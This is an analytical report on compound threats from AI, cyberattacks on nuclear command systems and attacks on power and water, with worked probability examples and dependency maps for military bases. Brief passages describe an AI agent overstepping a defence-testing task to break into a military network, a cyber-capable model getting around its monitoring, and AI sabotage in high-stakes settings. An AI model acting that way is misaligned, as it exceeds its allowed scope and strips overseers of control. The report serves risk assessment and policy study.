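# Assessing combined threats from AI, cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, and attacks on power and water

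## What compound threats are and which systems they involve

A compound threat is a combination of two or more hazards whose joint probability or harm differs from what assessing each hazard separately would imply. This report covers combinations involving artificial intelligence, cyber intrusion into the systems that control nuclear weapons, and attacks on electricity and water supplies.

In a hypothetical crisis between two nuclear-armed states, a blackout hits part of one country, and a nuclear base there switches to backup power. In the same hours, operators of that country's missile-warning system find signs that someone has broken into it. An engineer looking only at the blackout would see that the base's generators started as they should, and a security analyst looking only at the intrusion might see ordinary spying. The country's leader, however, has both reports at once and has to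 judge whether the other side is preparing a nuclear attack. A misreading is a mistaken judgement that failures or intrusions are preparation for a nuclear attack.

### How threats combine

A common cause is one condition that makes several failures more likely at once. An international crisis, for example, gives a hostile state reasons both to break into a rival's warning system and to attack its power grid. The probability that the intrusion and the blackout both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities only if the two events are independent. An assessor who multiplies the separate figures when a crisis makes both events more likely will get an answer that is too low. A shared supplier can have the same effect without hostile intent, since one faulty update may reach both a power company and a military contractor.

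A cascade is a failure in one system that causes failures in others that depend on it. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas caused a failure in natural gas production that spread to gas-fired power stations, then to the wider grid and water distribution, according to *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks*.

The two patterns often occur together. Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016), in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*, describe a small case from Rome in 2004. A pipe broke and flooded a telecommunications centre. The flood knocked out the main power supply, kept the backup generators from starting and damaged the batteries, so a single common cause defeated three layers of protection. The loss of the centre then cascaded to other systems. Fiumicino airport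 closed its check-in, banks and post offices had delays, and the local power distributor lost remote monitoring and control of its network. Stergiopoulos and colleagues also cite statistics drawn from media reports, in which cascades are more frequent than expected but rarely reach systems four or five steps down the chain. That is a reason to be wary of scenarios with very long chains of consequences, though news reports probably miss some of the less visible effects late in a chain.

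Two threats together can also do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. A cyberattack that a grid could absorb on a mild day may black out a district during a heatwave, when the spare capacity is already in use. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (Avraam, Ceferino and Dvorkin, 2022) models this for New York State. It assumes a heatwave that raises electricity demand by 9% and an attacker who chooses targets to leave as much demand as possible unserved, anticipating how the grid operator will respond. In the model, the heatwave alone may cause no outages and the cyberattack alone leaves 4% of demand on Long Island unserved, but together they leave 13% unserved and affect almost 600,000 customers. The attacker is close to a worst case, with complete knowledge of the grid and perfect timing, so the finding that the combination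 adds harm is more reliable than the estimate of how much it adds.

Infrastructure researchers call a failure "escalating" when one disruption makes another, independent disruption worse. The term is unrelated to nuclear escalation.

The hypothetical case shows all three patterns. The crisis raises the chance of both events. The blackout reaches the base because the base draws power from the civilian grid. The two reports together alarm a leader far more than either would alone, and no power-flow model will capture this harm because it depends on a person's judgement.

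### What nuclear command systems do

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, support decisions and carry orders to nuclear forces. In *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) count more than 250 components in the American system, which accumulated over decades without a single design. The Pentagon lists five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. To follow a crisis, a reader only needs to trace a warning from the sensors to the president and an order from the president to the forces.

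Missile warning starts with satellites that detect a missile's heat within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track it in mid-flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes "dual phenomenology", the practice of assessing an attack with two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as radar and infrared. A fault that affects only one kind of sensor should therefore not lead to a false confirmation of an attack. An intruder who could interfere with both kinds, or with the point where their data are combined, would weaken that protection.

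Decision support turns the raw detections into information a leader can use. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) explains that software calculates trajectories, points of impact and time to target, while analysts check the tracks against intelligence to judge whether the alarm is false. In the United States, only the president can authorise nuclear use. After a warning, the president would join an emergency conference that includes the secretary of defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces. The conference would be short because an intercontinental missile can arrive in under thirty minutes.

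If the president gives an order, command posts transmit it to missile silos, bombers and submarines. They can use land lines, satellites, relay aircraft or very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater far enough to reach submerged submarines. Some of these links run over commercial infrastructure. Most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, an overlap that specialists call entanglement.

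The whole arrangement must satisfy what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement. Weapons must always be available when the president orders their use, whatever the conditions, and must never launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. These two demands conflict. Extra communication paths and quick procedures help genuine orders get through, but they also create more openings for false ones. Extra checks close some of those openings but add ways for a genuine order to fail. In the invented case, the blackout mainly affects "always", because the base now depends on its generators. The intrusion could affect both, depending on what the intruder can change.

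Conclusions about American NC3 may not hold for other nuclear states, whose systems are organised differently. Saltini and colleagues describe the Russian system as vast and old, like the American one, and the Chinese system as simpler and free of Cold War hardware. India and Pakistan keep their command hubs close to their political centres, which raises concern about single points of failure.

### How a grid and a water plant are run

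A power grid has to keep supply matched to demand from moment to moment. Instruments in power stations and substations measure voltage and current, controllers adjust generators and open or close circuit breakers, and staff in a control room oversee the system. In a water plant, pumps draw water from a river or well and push it through filters, dosing equipment adds disinfectant, and more pumps and valves send the water to tanks and homes.

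Power and water systems have much the same control layout. A small industrial computer near the machine controls it directly. For example, it might read the water level in a tank and start a pump when the level falls too low. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system brings readings from many sites to an operator's screen and carries commands back.

These computers and controllers are operational technology (OT), which runs physical machinery such as pumps, valves and breakers. *Critical Utility Infrastructural Resilience* (2012) also lists generators, water filters and dam gates. The office network, or information technology (IT), handles email, billing, payroll and records. An IT failure exposes or destroys information and may stop paperwork, while an OT failure can stop a pump, cut power to a district or damage a machine. An office can restart its mail server overnight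 to install a security fix, but a treatment plant has to keep water flowing, so old OT software tends to stay in use longer.

The significance of a reported "cyberattack on a water company" therefore depends on which network the intruder reached. Someone who has copied the billing records cannot move a valve unless the billing network connects to the one that controls the valves. Such connections have become more common. *Investigating SCADA Failures in Interdependent Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2014) notes that engineers did not originally design SCADA for remote access, but that most such systems now have an internet connection. That claim is more than a decade old and does not establish whether a particular plant is connected, so an assessor has to ask. The evidence that an attack on OT can break machinery is stronger. The same paper cites Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at physical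 equipment in Iran's nuclear programme.

Water also depends on power. Lewis and Petit's *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis* gives the everyday example of an electrical substation that supplies both a neighbourhood's homes and the pump stations that bring those homes water. An attacker might therefore be able to interrupt a town's water by disabling a substation, without attacking the water company.

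### Three routes to nuclear use

A crisis of the kind in the invented case could end in nuclear use by any of these routes:

- *Deliberate escalation*: a leader takes a conflict to nuclear use on purpose, as a chosen means to an end.
- *Inadvertent escalation*: a leader deliberately uses nuclear weapons, but as the result of steps that nobody intended to lead there.
- *Accidental use*: nuclear use that no authorised leader chose.

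Official American documents usually list "unauthorised" use separately from accidents. Under the definition above, unauthorised use counts as accidental, because an officer who launches without an order is not an authorised leader.

The same two events, a power cut and an intrusion into the warning system, fit each route. Escalation is deliberate if the rival state carried out both as the opening moves of a nuclear strike it had already decided on. It is inadvertent if the rival's intelligence service was only gathering information, the blackout had a separate cause, and the leader under pressure misread the two events and struck first. Nuclear use is accidental if the intrusion corrupted part of the command system and caused a weapon to launch without a valid order.

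Accidental use violates the requirement that nuclear weapons never be used without authorisation. Locks, codes and authentication exist to prevent it. Inadvertent escalation can happen even when every part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is working, because officers can correctly carry out an authentic order that was based on a false belief. Safeguards against unauthorised launch don't prevent this, but more time and better information might.

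### Four roles for AI

AI can be part of a compound threat as an attacker's tool, a component of a military or utility system, a source of false information, or an agent acting outside its instructions. The evidence is stronger for some of these roles than for others, so an assessor should consider them separately.

AI can increase an attacker's speed, reach or chance of success, an effect called uplift. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that AI safety researchers have focused on a future misaligned superintelligence and so underestimated what existing capabilities could do in cyberspace. Even limited damage to nuclear systems can be dangerous. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI-enabled cyberattacks could harass parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in ways that look like an attack on nuclear capabilities,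 and that the wrong state might be blamed.

Researchers disagree about how far AI is already part of NC3. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into these systems, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems almost certain. Saltini and colleagues, writing two months earlier, judged it highly likely that integration was already under way. They acknowledge that they are inferring this from public material on a largely classified subject. They cite AI companies' work with American nuclear weapons laboratories, which is weak evidence that warning centres use AI. Their other evidence, a statement by the head of US Strategic Command that AI will be central to NC3 modernisation, is stronger, but it concerns plans rather than current use.

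Later developments somewhat support Saltini and colleagues, at least on warning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to identify threats. She also describes machine-learning software, in development in 2024, that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Tools like these could make a misreading less likely, and Agahi adds that AI might help operators recognise a faulty sensor. American policy keeps a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decision. But people under time pressure tend to trust machines too much, a habit known as automation bias, and the policy is still met if the person accepts a tool's mistaken summary. A grid operator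 who relies on a model to forecast demand faces a milder version of the same problem.

An attacker can spread false information without access to any protected system. Shanahan gives the example of fabricated audio or video in which a political or military leader appears to make a statement about the crisis. He adds that language models could produce disinformation tailored to distort the indicators used for strategic warning. In the invented case, a convincing recording of a rival general claiming credit for the blackout might do more harm than the blackout itself. The argument rests on hypothetical examples, and no recorded case of such a forgery in a nuclear crisis supports it.

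An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little or no human direction. Shanahan expects that enforcing limits on what advanced agents do will be much harder than directing them toward a particular task. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a poorly specified objective can be enough to make an agent dangerous, without anything like malice. Suppose a company tells an agent to test the company's defences, and the agent goes on to break into a military network. The government that runs the network would have no quick way to know that no other government had ordered the intrusion.

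The roles can also mix. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) analyses its risks one at a time but acknowledges that real risks interconnect, giving the example of an AI race that ends in an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. Sienicki and Sienicki add that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. If a utility's control room and a military intelligence office both relied on the same model, a single flaw could mislead both at the same time, and neither would have reason to suspect a shared cause.

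## Deciding whether separate risk assessments are enough

A joint assessment is expensive because it needs grid engineers, security analysts and specialists in nuclear command to work on the same problem, and some of them hold secrets they can't share with the others. Governments and companies already assess blackouts, intrusions and nuclear dangers separately, and separate assessments are good enough for many pairs of hazards. Two tests help an assessor find out whether they are enough for a particular pair.

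For two events, A and B, the probability test compares the chance that both happen, P(A and B), with the product P(A) × P(B), which is the right figure if one event happening doesn't change the chance of the other. The harm test compares the harm when both happen with the sum of the harms each would do alone. Separate assessments are enough if the two figures are close in both tests.

The tests fit together in one formula. Call the harm of both events, minus the sum of their separate harms, the *extra harm*. The average harm per year is then:

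P(A) × harm of A + P(B) × harm of B + P(A and B) × extra harm

Separate assessments supply the first two terms but leave out the last. If the extra harm is zero, the last term is zero however strongly the events are linked. Suppose one cold spell bursts water mains in two distant towns, each with its own repair crew. The average total damage is still the sum of each town's average damage. The link matters only to someone who has to plan for the worst year, such as an insurer who might have to pay both towns at once. If the towns share a repair crew, one has to wait, and the extra harm is no longer zero.

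When the extra harm is large, an error in P(A and B) causes a large error in the total. An assessor can often check whether this matters before estimating any link between the events, because P(A and B) can never exceed the smaller of the two separate probabilities. The assessor multiplies the extra harm by that smaller probability, and if even this worst case would not change anyone's decision, the joint assessment can stop there. The acceptable error also depends on the decision. An error that is trivial for a utility's maintenance budget may be serious for a government deciding how to protect a missile-warning centre.

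### A worked example

In the earlier invented crisis between two nuclear-armed states, event A is a loss of mains power at a nuclear base caused by a cyberattack, and event B is an intrusion or unexplained fault in a warning or communications system. Suppose the annual probability is 2% for A and 1% for B. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

If the events are independent, the chance of both in one year is 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02%, which is about once in 5,000 years.

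Now suppose that a serious crisis between the two states, the common cause, occurs in 5% of years. Let P(A|crisis), the conditional probability of A given that a crisis has happened, be 0.30, and let P(B|crisis) be 0.16. The separate yearly probabilities of A and B stay at 2% and 1%, so both events must be rarer than that in calm years.

| Illustrative figures | Crisis years | Calm years | All years |
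|---|---|---|---|
| Share of years | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Chance of A | 30% | 0.53% | 2% |
| Chance of B | 16% | 0.21% | 1% |
| Chance of both | 4.8% | 0.001% | 0.24% |

The chance of both in a crisis year is 0.30 × 0.16, or 4.8%. Since only 5% of years are crisis years, they contribute 0.24% to the yearly probability, and calm years add almost nothing. The illustrative joint probability is therefore about twelve times the 0.02% that independence implies. Two specialists who each studied one system could not see this difference, even if each got that system's yearly probability exactly right.

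The table assumes that A and B are independent within a crisis year. If one attacker planned both, the true figure would be even higher. A crisis could also make either event less likely, since operators might disconnect vulnerable systems, or a rival might stay out of the warning network for fear of provoking a war. A common cause raises the joint probability above the product only if it makes both events more likely. If a crisis raised only the chance of the intrusion, multiplying the two probabilities would still give the right answer.

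The factor of twelve depends heavily on the two crisis probabilities. Lowering them to an illustrative 0.10 and 0.05, with everything else unchanged, reduces the joint probability to about 0.04%, less than twice the independent figure, even though a crisis would still make each event about five times as likely as in an average year. The assessor therefore has to estimate how much more common crises make attacks, not just show that they do. This later requires a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events with a conditional probability for each.

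Yearly figures also leave out timing. A blackout in March and an intrusion in October count as "both" in the table, though no leader would have to interpret them together. If the events are independent, the illustrative chance that they occur in the same week is about 0.0004% a year. If the crisis lasts four weeks and both events occur at random times during it, the chance is about 0.06%, more than 150 times higher. An assessor concerned with misreading should therefore define the joint event as both happening within hours or days of each other.

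The pair fails the harm test as well. As an illustration, say each event alone causes 10 units of harm, for repairs and investigation, while the two together cause 1,000, because they carry some small chance that a leader misreads them and uses nuclear weapons. Separate assessments would then give an average harm of 0.3 units a year. The last term of the formula, which separate assessments leave out, raises the total to about 0.5 if the events are independent and about 2.7 if crises link them.

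Russia's war in Ukraine gives some reason to take both tests seriously. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk* (2026), Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describes the cyber operation against Viasat's satellite network on the eve of the full-scale invasion in February 2022. It disrupted internet access and critical infrastructure across Ukraine, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States attributed it to Moscow. The case shows a state timing a cyberattack to a war, as the example assumes. But one case is weak evidence of how often that happens, and it does not help in judging whether 0.30 is a sensible number.

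For the harm test, Wan cites the Ukrainian drone strikes of June 2025, which by his count damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers. He argues that the result could have been catastrophic if Moscow had seen the strikes as a deliberate Western attempt to undermine its nuclear forces. That is plausible, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so the episode is also evidence that a country's leaders can tolerate an alarming attack on their nuclear forces during a war.

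### How current practice divides the risks

No single profession covers both events in the example, and the main frameworks for AI risk don't treat them as one problem either. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI keeps a separate threat model for each and sets thresholds called High and Critical. Nuclear and radiological risk is only a "research category", which the company studies but doesn't yet formally track. That category covers the risk that a model might help someone develop or obtain a nuclear or radiological weapon. Breaking into another state's warning system would instead count as a cybersecurity risk.

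OpenAI's description of its Critical cyber level mentions hacking military or industrial systems, so the level covers both halves of the invented case. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at that level for the first time. The company judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such a model could itself be a common cause, since attackers could use it against a grid and a warning system in the same week. But the threshold measures what the model can do to a target and doesn't estimate what happens when two targets fail together.

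The categories may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

OpenAI also wrote a broader document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements, including those of California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It uses the Code's four risk categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* likewise set separate capability levels for CBRN, cyber, manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment.

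The four European headings would cover only part of the invented case. An AI-assisted intrusion is cyber offence. A forged recording of a rival general is harmful manipulation, although OpenAI's definition is aimed more at influence operations and elections than at deceiving a single leader. An AI agent that breaks into a military network while testing its owner's defences is loss of control. The leader's misreading fits none of the headings, because it is a human judgement and no test of a model will reveal it. Different teams might also study the pieces with different tools. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but its approach to manipulation is still exploratory. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that OpenAI would handle persuasion risks outside that framework.

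Thresholds for harm can also lead analysts to miss combined threats. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes cases where a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A short blackout at a base and a quiet intrusion in a radar network might each fall far below that threshold. Analysts could disagree about whether the two together count as a single incident, and an analyst who screened them separately might discard both.

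Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides the risks differently, with four thresholds: help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research in key domains. None is specific to cyberattacks or nuclear command. The threshold for misaligned AI comes closest, since Anthropic expects that it may later apply to systems deployed within governments. But it concerns sabotage by the AI system itself, of a kind that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, so it would not cover a human attacker who used AI to cut power to a base.

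Both companies recognise some links between categories that fit the common-cause pattern, in which one capability makes the other dangers worse. OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could get around its monitoring, weakening the company's ability to manage every other risk. Anthropic says automated AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

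Neither company's published list of risks and thresholds requires scenarios that cross categories, which would go much further than recognising such links. Anthropic comes nearer with its Risk Reports, which it has committed to publishing every three to six months. Each must assess every threat model and then the overall risk. The developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) that the evaluation group METR hosts on its website has the same two stages, with a judgement on each selected risk and another on "overall systemic risk". The overall stage would be the natural place to examine combinations, but the wording does not stop a company from completing it by reporting the worst of its separate results.

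Companies have a good reason to divide risks this way. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it is measurable, meaning that the company can build evaluations that closely follow the potential for harm. Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it finds software flaws, but the developer can't test how a foreign president will interpret a power cut and has no access to the classified systems involved. The frameworks exist to help companies decide whether to release a model, and the categories serve that purpose fairly well, but they are poorly suited to a government's assessment of nuclear risk.

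The wider research literature has the same gap. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that published AI risk scenarios tend to focus on one domain, such as cyber or biological threats, and seldom follow the whole chain from hazard to harm. It also found that attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between the probabilities of different events, which is the mistake in the 0.02% figure. The paper notes that the EU Code explicitly calls for systemic risk modelling. This could prompt better work, though a signatory that modelled each of the four risks thoroughly but separately could still miss the combinations.

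Diplomats also divide the subject. Writing for the Global Challenges Foundation, Wan judges that multilateral talks on nuclear, cyber and space issues remain "siloed", with little contact between the people who work on each. He adds that discussion of nuclear weapons and new technology has concentrated on AI inside NC3, though he considers the entanglement of nuclear and conventional missions arguably more worrying. This is one expert's view, not a survey of negotiations, but the worked example gives it some support because neither the blackout nor the intrusion requires any AI inside the command system.

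### The objection from conjunction

There is a serious case against writing joint scenarios. Adding a detail can never make a scenario more probable, and nearly always makes it less so. If a scenario has six steps, and each has a 50% chance once the previous ones have happened, the probability of the whole scenario is below 2%. Yet most readers find the detailed version more believable, because each step seems to explain the next.

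Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who named this error the conjunction fallacy, showed in 1983 that experts make it too. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though an invasion of Poland was only one way relations might break down. A scenario in which AI helps a hostile state black out a base, penetrate a radar network and frighten a president combines even more events, so experts may overestimate its likelihood in the same way.

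The objection also matters in practice, because an official who has just read a vivid account of the double failure may pay for protection against it and neglect a generator that doesn't start. In the illustrative example, the base loses power without any fault in the warning system in 1.76% of years, about seven times as often as both happen.

Defenders of joint assessment reply that they claim only that two failures together are more likely than the product of their separate probabilities, which is the figure separate assessments imply, not that two failures are more likely than one. Under the conjunction rule, the joint probability in the illustrative example can't exceed 1%, the probability of the rarer event. A figure of 0.24% is within that limit but twelve times the independent estimate. The seven-to-one ratio doesn't settle where the money should go either, because that depends on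 probability multiplied by harm. With the illustrative harms given earlier, the rare double failure accounts for most of the expected damage.

A particular scenario may be very unlikely even when the outcome it illustrates is not, because many other scenarios lead to the same outcome. The blackout might come through the grid operator or through a supplier, and the alarming signal might come from a satellite link or a ground radar. Twenty such routes at an illustrative 0.01% a year each could add up to 0.2% a year. So an assessor should add up the probabilities of the routes rather than judge the danger by one scenario.

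The reply's sum is exact only if the routes don't overlap. An attack that enters through a supplier and then reaches the grid operator could easily be counted twice. Long lists also bring back the bias that the objection warned about. In later experiments, Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people give an outcome a higher total probability when it is split into named possibilities than when they judge it whole. An assessor can therefore raise the total by thinking of more routes, without learning anything new.

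A pair of hazards that clearly fails the two tests still needs a joint assessment, despite this objection. But the objection is a reason to keep the event broad, as in "loss of mains power at a base and an unexplained warning fault within two days of each other during a crisis", and to leave the attacker's identity and methods out of the probability estimate. For the same reason, the conditional probabilities need a check that doesn't depend on how convincing the story is.

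The separate probabilities limit how likely a blackout can be during a crisis. If a crisis occurs in 5% of years and the base loses power to a cyberattack in 2% of years, the chance of such a blackout in a crisis year can't be more than 0.40. At 0.40, every year with a blackout would also be a crisis year. These figures are illustrative, but the same calculation applies to real ones. An expert who reads a vivid scenario and puts the chance at 0.60 has to lower that number or explain why crises are rarer, or blackouts more common, than the separate estimates.

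## Mapping what nuclear forces, power grids and water systems depend on

Once a pair of hazards has failed the two tests, the assessor needs to know how a failure could spread between the systems involved. A dependency map records what each essential function needs, how long it could continue without each one, and which of those needs it shares with other functions. A spreadsheet is enough to hold the map, and most of the work is asking people questions.

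### Building the map

American law already requires much of this mapping for electricity at military bases. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires planners to identify each base's critical missions, the energy those missions need and for how long, where that energy now comes from, and how long any backup would last. The Department of Defense's *Metrics and Standards for Energy Resilience at Military Installations* (2021), a memorandum that implements the law, also requires planners to record which missions get backup power first and whether staff could carry out a mission some other way.

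A joint assessment has to cover the same questions for water, telecommunications, fuel, staff and software. It should start from functions, such as "pass missile warnings to the country's leaders", because a list of the equipment on a base omits everything outside the base. The last step, which the American list leaves out, is to compare the functions and look for needs they share.

A map for the invented country in the earlier example might look like this. Each cell gives a backup and how long it lasts, and the figures are illustrative.

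| Need | Warning centre | Missile field | Water plant | Grid control room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mains power | Generator, 7 days | Generators, 7 days | Generator and stored water, 60 hours | Generator, 3 days |
| Telecoms lines | Satellite link, no set limit | Radio, no set limit | Staff on site, 2 days | Satellite link, no set limit |
| Mains water | Tank, 48 hours | Tank, 5 days | Not needed | Bottled water, 4 days |

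The warning centre can run for only 108 hours, or four and a half days, without the grid, although it appears able to run for seven days. Its computers need cooling water, and the plant that supplies it can deliver for only 60 hours without mains power. The centre's own tank then lasts another 48 hours. The managers of the centre and the plant could each report their own figures correctly without either knowing how long the centre can actually run.

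Backup systems can also depend on the same suppliers. The warning centre and the grid control room both fall back on a satellite link, perhaps from the same operator, and one company may be contracted to refuel every generator. A blocked road from its depot would then threaten the fuel supply to all the generators at once.

Dependencies in real systems are hard to map. *Department of Defense Dependencies on Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the secretary of defense, found that power, fuel, communications, transport and water are highly interdependent. It also found that outsourcing hides some of the links, because bases buy services from companies that buy their own from smaller suppliers. One of its immediate recommendations was that the people responsible for a mission tell the base commander which outside services the mission needs. Some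 commanders probably don't have this information, or the Board would not have needed to recommend it.

### Power for American bases

The best public evidence is on American bases, and it indicates that they rely heavily on civilian power. In *Electricity demand is rising*, Dockery, Rickerson and Bazilian (2026) cite a 2009 review by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor, of the 34 bases whose operations a blackout would hamper most. Commercial grids were the main source of electricity for 31 of them. The count is old, but Dockery and colleagues argue that dependence has deepened as the military takes on more cyber, space and AI work that uses electricity.

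By the end of fiscal year 2030 (September 2030), the secretary of defense must ensure that all the power needed for critical missions is available at least 99.9% of the time. That allows up to 8.76 hours a year without power. The Pentagon's memorandum sets higher standards for some sites.

| Required availability | Downtime allowed a year | Critical missions covered |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8 hours 46 minutes | All, as a minimum |
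| 99.999% | 5 minutes 15 seconds | Operational headquarters, communications facilities, airfields and others |
| 99.9999% | 31 seconds | Missile fields, missile-warning radars, satellite control and others |

These standards apply to the power that reaches the mission's own equipment. A blackout in the surrounding district doesn't count as downtime for a missile field if its backup takes over at once, but a one-minute loss of power while a generator starts uses up almost two years of allowed downtime.

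Backups make such figures possible only if they fail independently of the grid. Suppose the grid is available 99.9% of the time and a generator fails to start in 1% of blackouts. The site then lacks power for 0.1% × 1% of the year, or about five minutes. If the storms that cause most blackouts also flood fuel tanks and block roads, so that the generator fails in 20% of blackouts, the site lacks power for about an hour and three-quarters a year. Routine tests would not reveal the difference, because the generator is just as reliable as before on ordinary days.

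An annual total also doesn't show when outages happen, so a critical mission at the 99.9% level could lose power for eight hours on the worst day of a crisis and still meet its target.

The Atlantic Council's *Dissolving the Fence* (2025) judged that the Pentagon was falling short of the 99.9% goal. For longer outages, the memorandum tells planners to prepare for at least 14 days of disruption but lets each service choose another figure. *Powering the Fight* (Emanuel, Rogers and Rickerson, 2026) reports that the Army and Navy aim for up to 14 days of backup power, while the Air Force, which operates the missile fields, aims for up to seven. It adds that most bases are still working towards these goals.

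Seven days is also about when generators become less dependable. Stockton and Paczkowski (2019) warn in *Strengthening Mission Assurance Against Emerging Threats* that in blackouts of more than a week, generators start to break down and fuel becomes harder to deliver. Emanuel and colleagues cite a study which found that even a well-maintained single generator can't guarantee power through an outage of several days. An assessor should therefore treat "14 days" on a planning document as a maximum that the site might not reach.

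Some bases may not have enough working backup power. *The Hidden Security Challenge* (Santos, 2026) is based on a literature review and 26 interviews with people in defence, energy and government. A recurring complaint in the study is that officials assume every base has enough backup and seldom check. The case study is Michigan, and interviews can't show how many generators would fail, but they are a reason to ask when each generator was last run under full load.

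The best check is a "black start" exercise, in which a base deliberately cuts itself off from the grid. In November 2020, Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey did this for more than 12 hours, affecting nearly every building. The Pentagon's memorandum requires each military department to run at least five such exercises a year through fiscal 2027, but limits each one to five days. The exercises therefore can't test the last two days of a seven-day backup or the last nine days of a 14-day one.

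### What happened at Minot

During the February 2021 winter storm that crippled gas and power supplies in Texas, part of the nuclear missile field at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota also lost power and ran on backup generators. Mark Correll, an Air Force official, described the outage in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee. *Let There Be Light* (2021), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported the testimony and counted 28 Air Force and Space Force installations that the storm affected. Dockery and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 military bases in Texas lost power for several days.

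The Minot case shows that a missile field can depend on outside electricity and that ordinary weather can interrupt the supply. Nothing in the magazine's account suggests that anyone lost control of a nuclear weapon or communications with the missiles, and the generators apparently worked. The lack of any report of a more serious failure is only mildly reassuring, because a public hearing is an unlikely place to disclose one.

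At Minot, unlike at the invented base, everyone knew that a storm had caused the outage, so no leader had to wonder whether a rival state was behind it. After a cyberattack in a crisis, the generators would work the same way, but leaders would be much more likely to misread the outage.

Earlier flooding at the same base, in 2011, kept staff from reaching seven launch facilities. A power study would miss this need for road access. Roads belong on the map as well, because repair crews and fuel trucks also need them.

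### Defense critical electric infrastructure

In 2015, Congress created a legal category, defense critical electric infrastructure, for the civilian power equipment that matters most to the military. It covers "any electric infrastructure that serves a critical defense facility" but is not owned or operated by the facility's owner or operator. A utility-owned substation that feeds a missile-warning radar could qualify. The Departments of Energy and Defense designated the critical facilities in 2019, and the Energy Department notified the utilities that serve them.

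According to Dockery and colleagues, designation keeps information about the most important lines and substations from public disclosure but doesn't oblige a utility to restore them first. They found no federal or state rule that requires a utility to put a base ahead of an ordinary household. Dominion Energy, which serves the large naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, gives priority to hospitals, emergency services and water plants in its restoration order and doesn't mention defence facilities. Since 1980, California has exempted agencies essential to national defence from rotating blackouts, which are planned cuts during a shortage, but the exemption doesn't cover repairs after a storm.

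The Department of Energy (2020) said it could issue emergency orders to maintain or speed up service to critical defence facilities, and it had already published procedures for issuing grid security orders quickly (Department of Energy, 2018). The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes an older power that lets the department require almost any temporary change to how the electricity system runs. But an order works better if the utility already knows which equipment serves which mission and has planned the repair.

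Critics say this planning has hardly begun. Emanuel et al. and Dockery et al. both write that the two departments have not implemented a partnership they agreed in September 2020, nor most of the advice they received on strengthening the programme. The papers are not independent, since they share an author, Wilson Rickerson, whose firm advises on military energy.

Other evidence supports them, however. *DOE, Pentagon misaligned on military grid defense program* (Vasquez, 2022) described a report for the Energy Department in which utility officials complained that there was little follow-up after the 2019 notices and that they didn't know which department was in charge. The utilities also wanted federal money for upgrades, which gave them a motive to complain. One official remarked, "The Pentagon never imagines that it could get F-35s for free." The Defense Science Board, which has no such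 motive, found two years later that the Pentagon had still not stated its priorities for restoring power after a serious outage.

"Unused" is therefore slightly too strong. The government has designated facilities, notified utilities and protected information, but it has done little to restore power to bases sooner. An assessor drawing a dependency map should assume that a base will wait as long for mains power as the surrounding district, unless the local utility confirms otherwise.

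### How power and water failures feed each other

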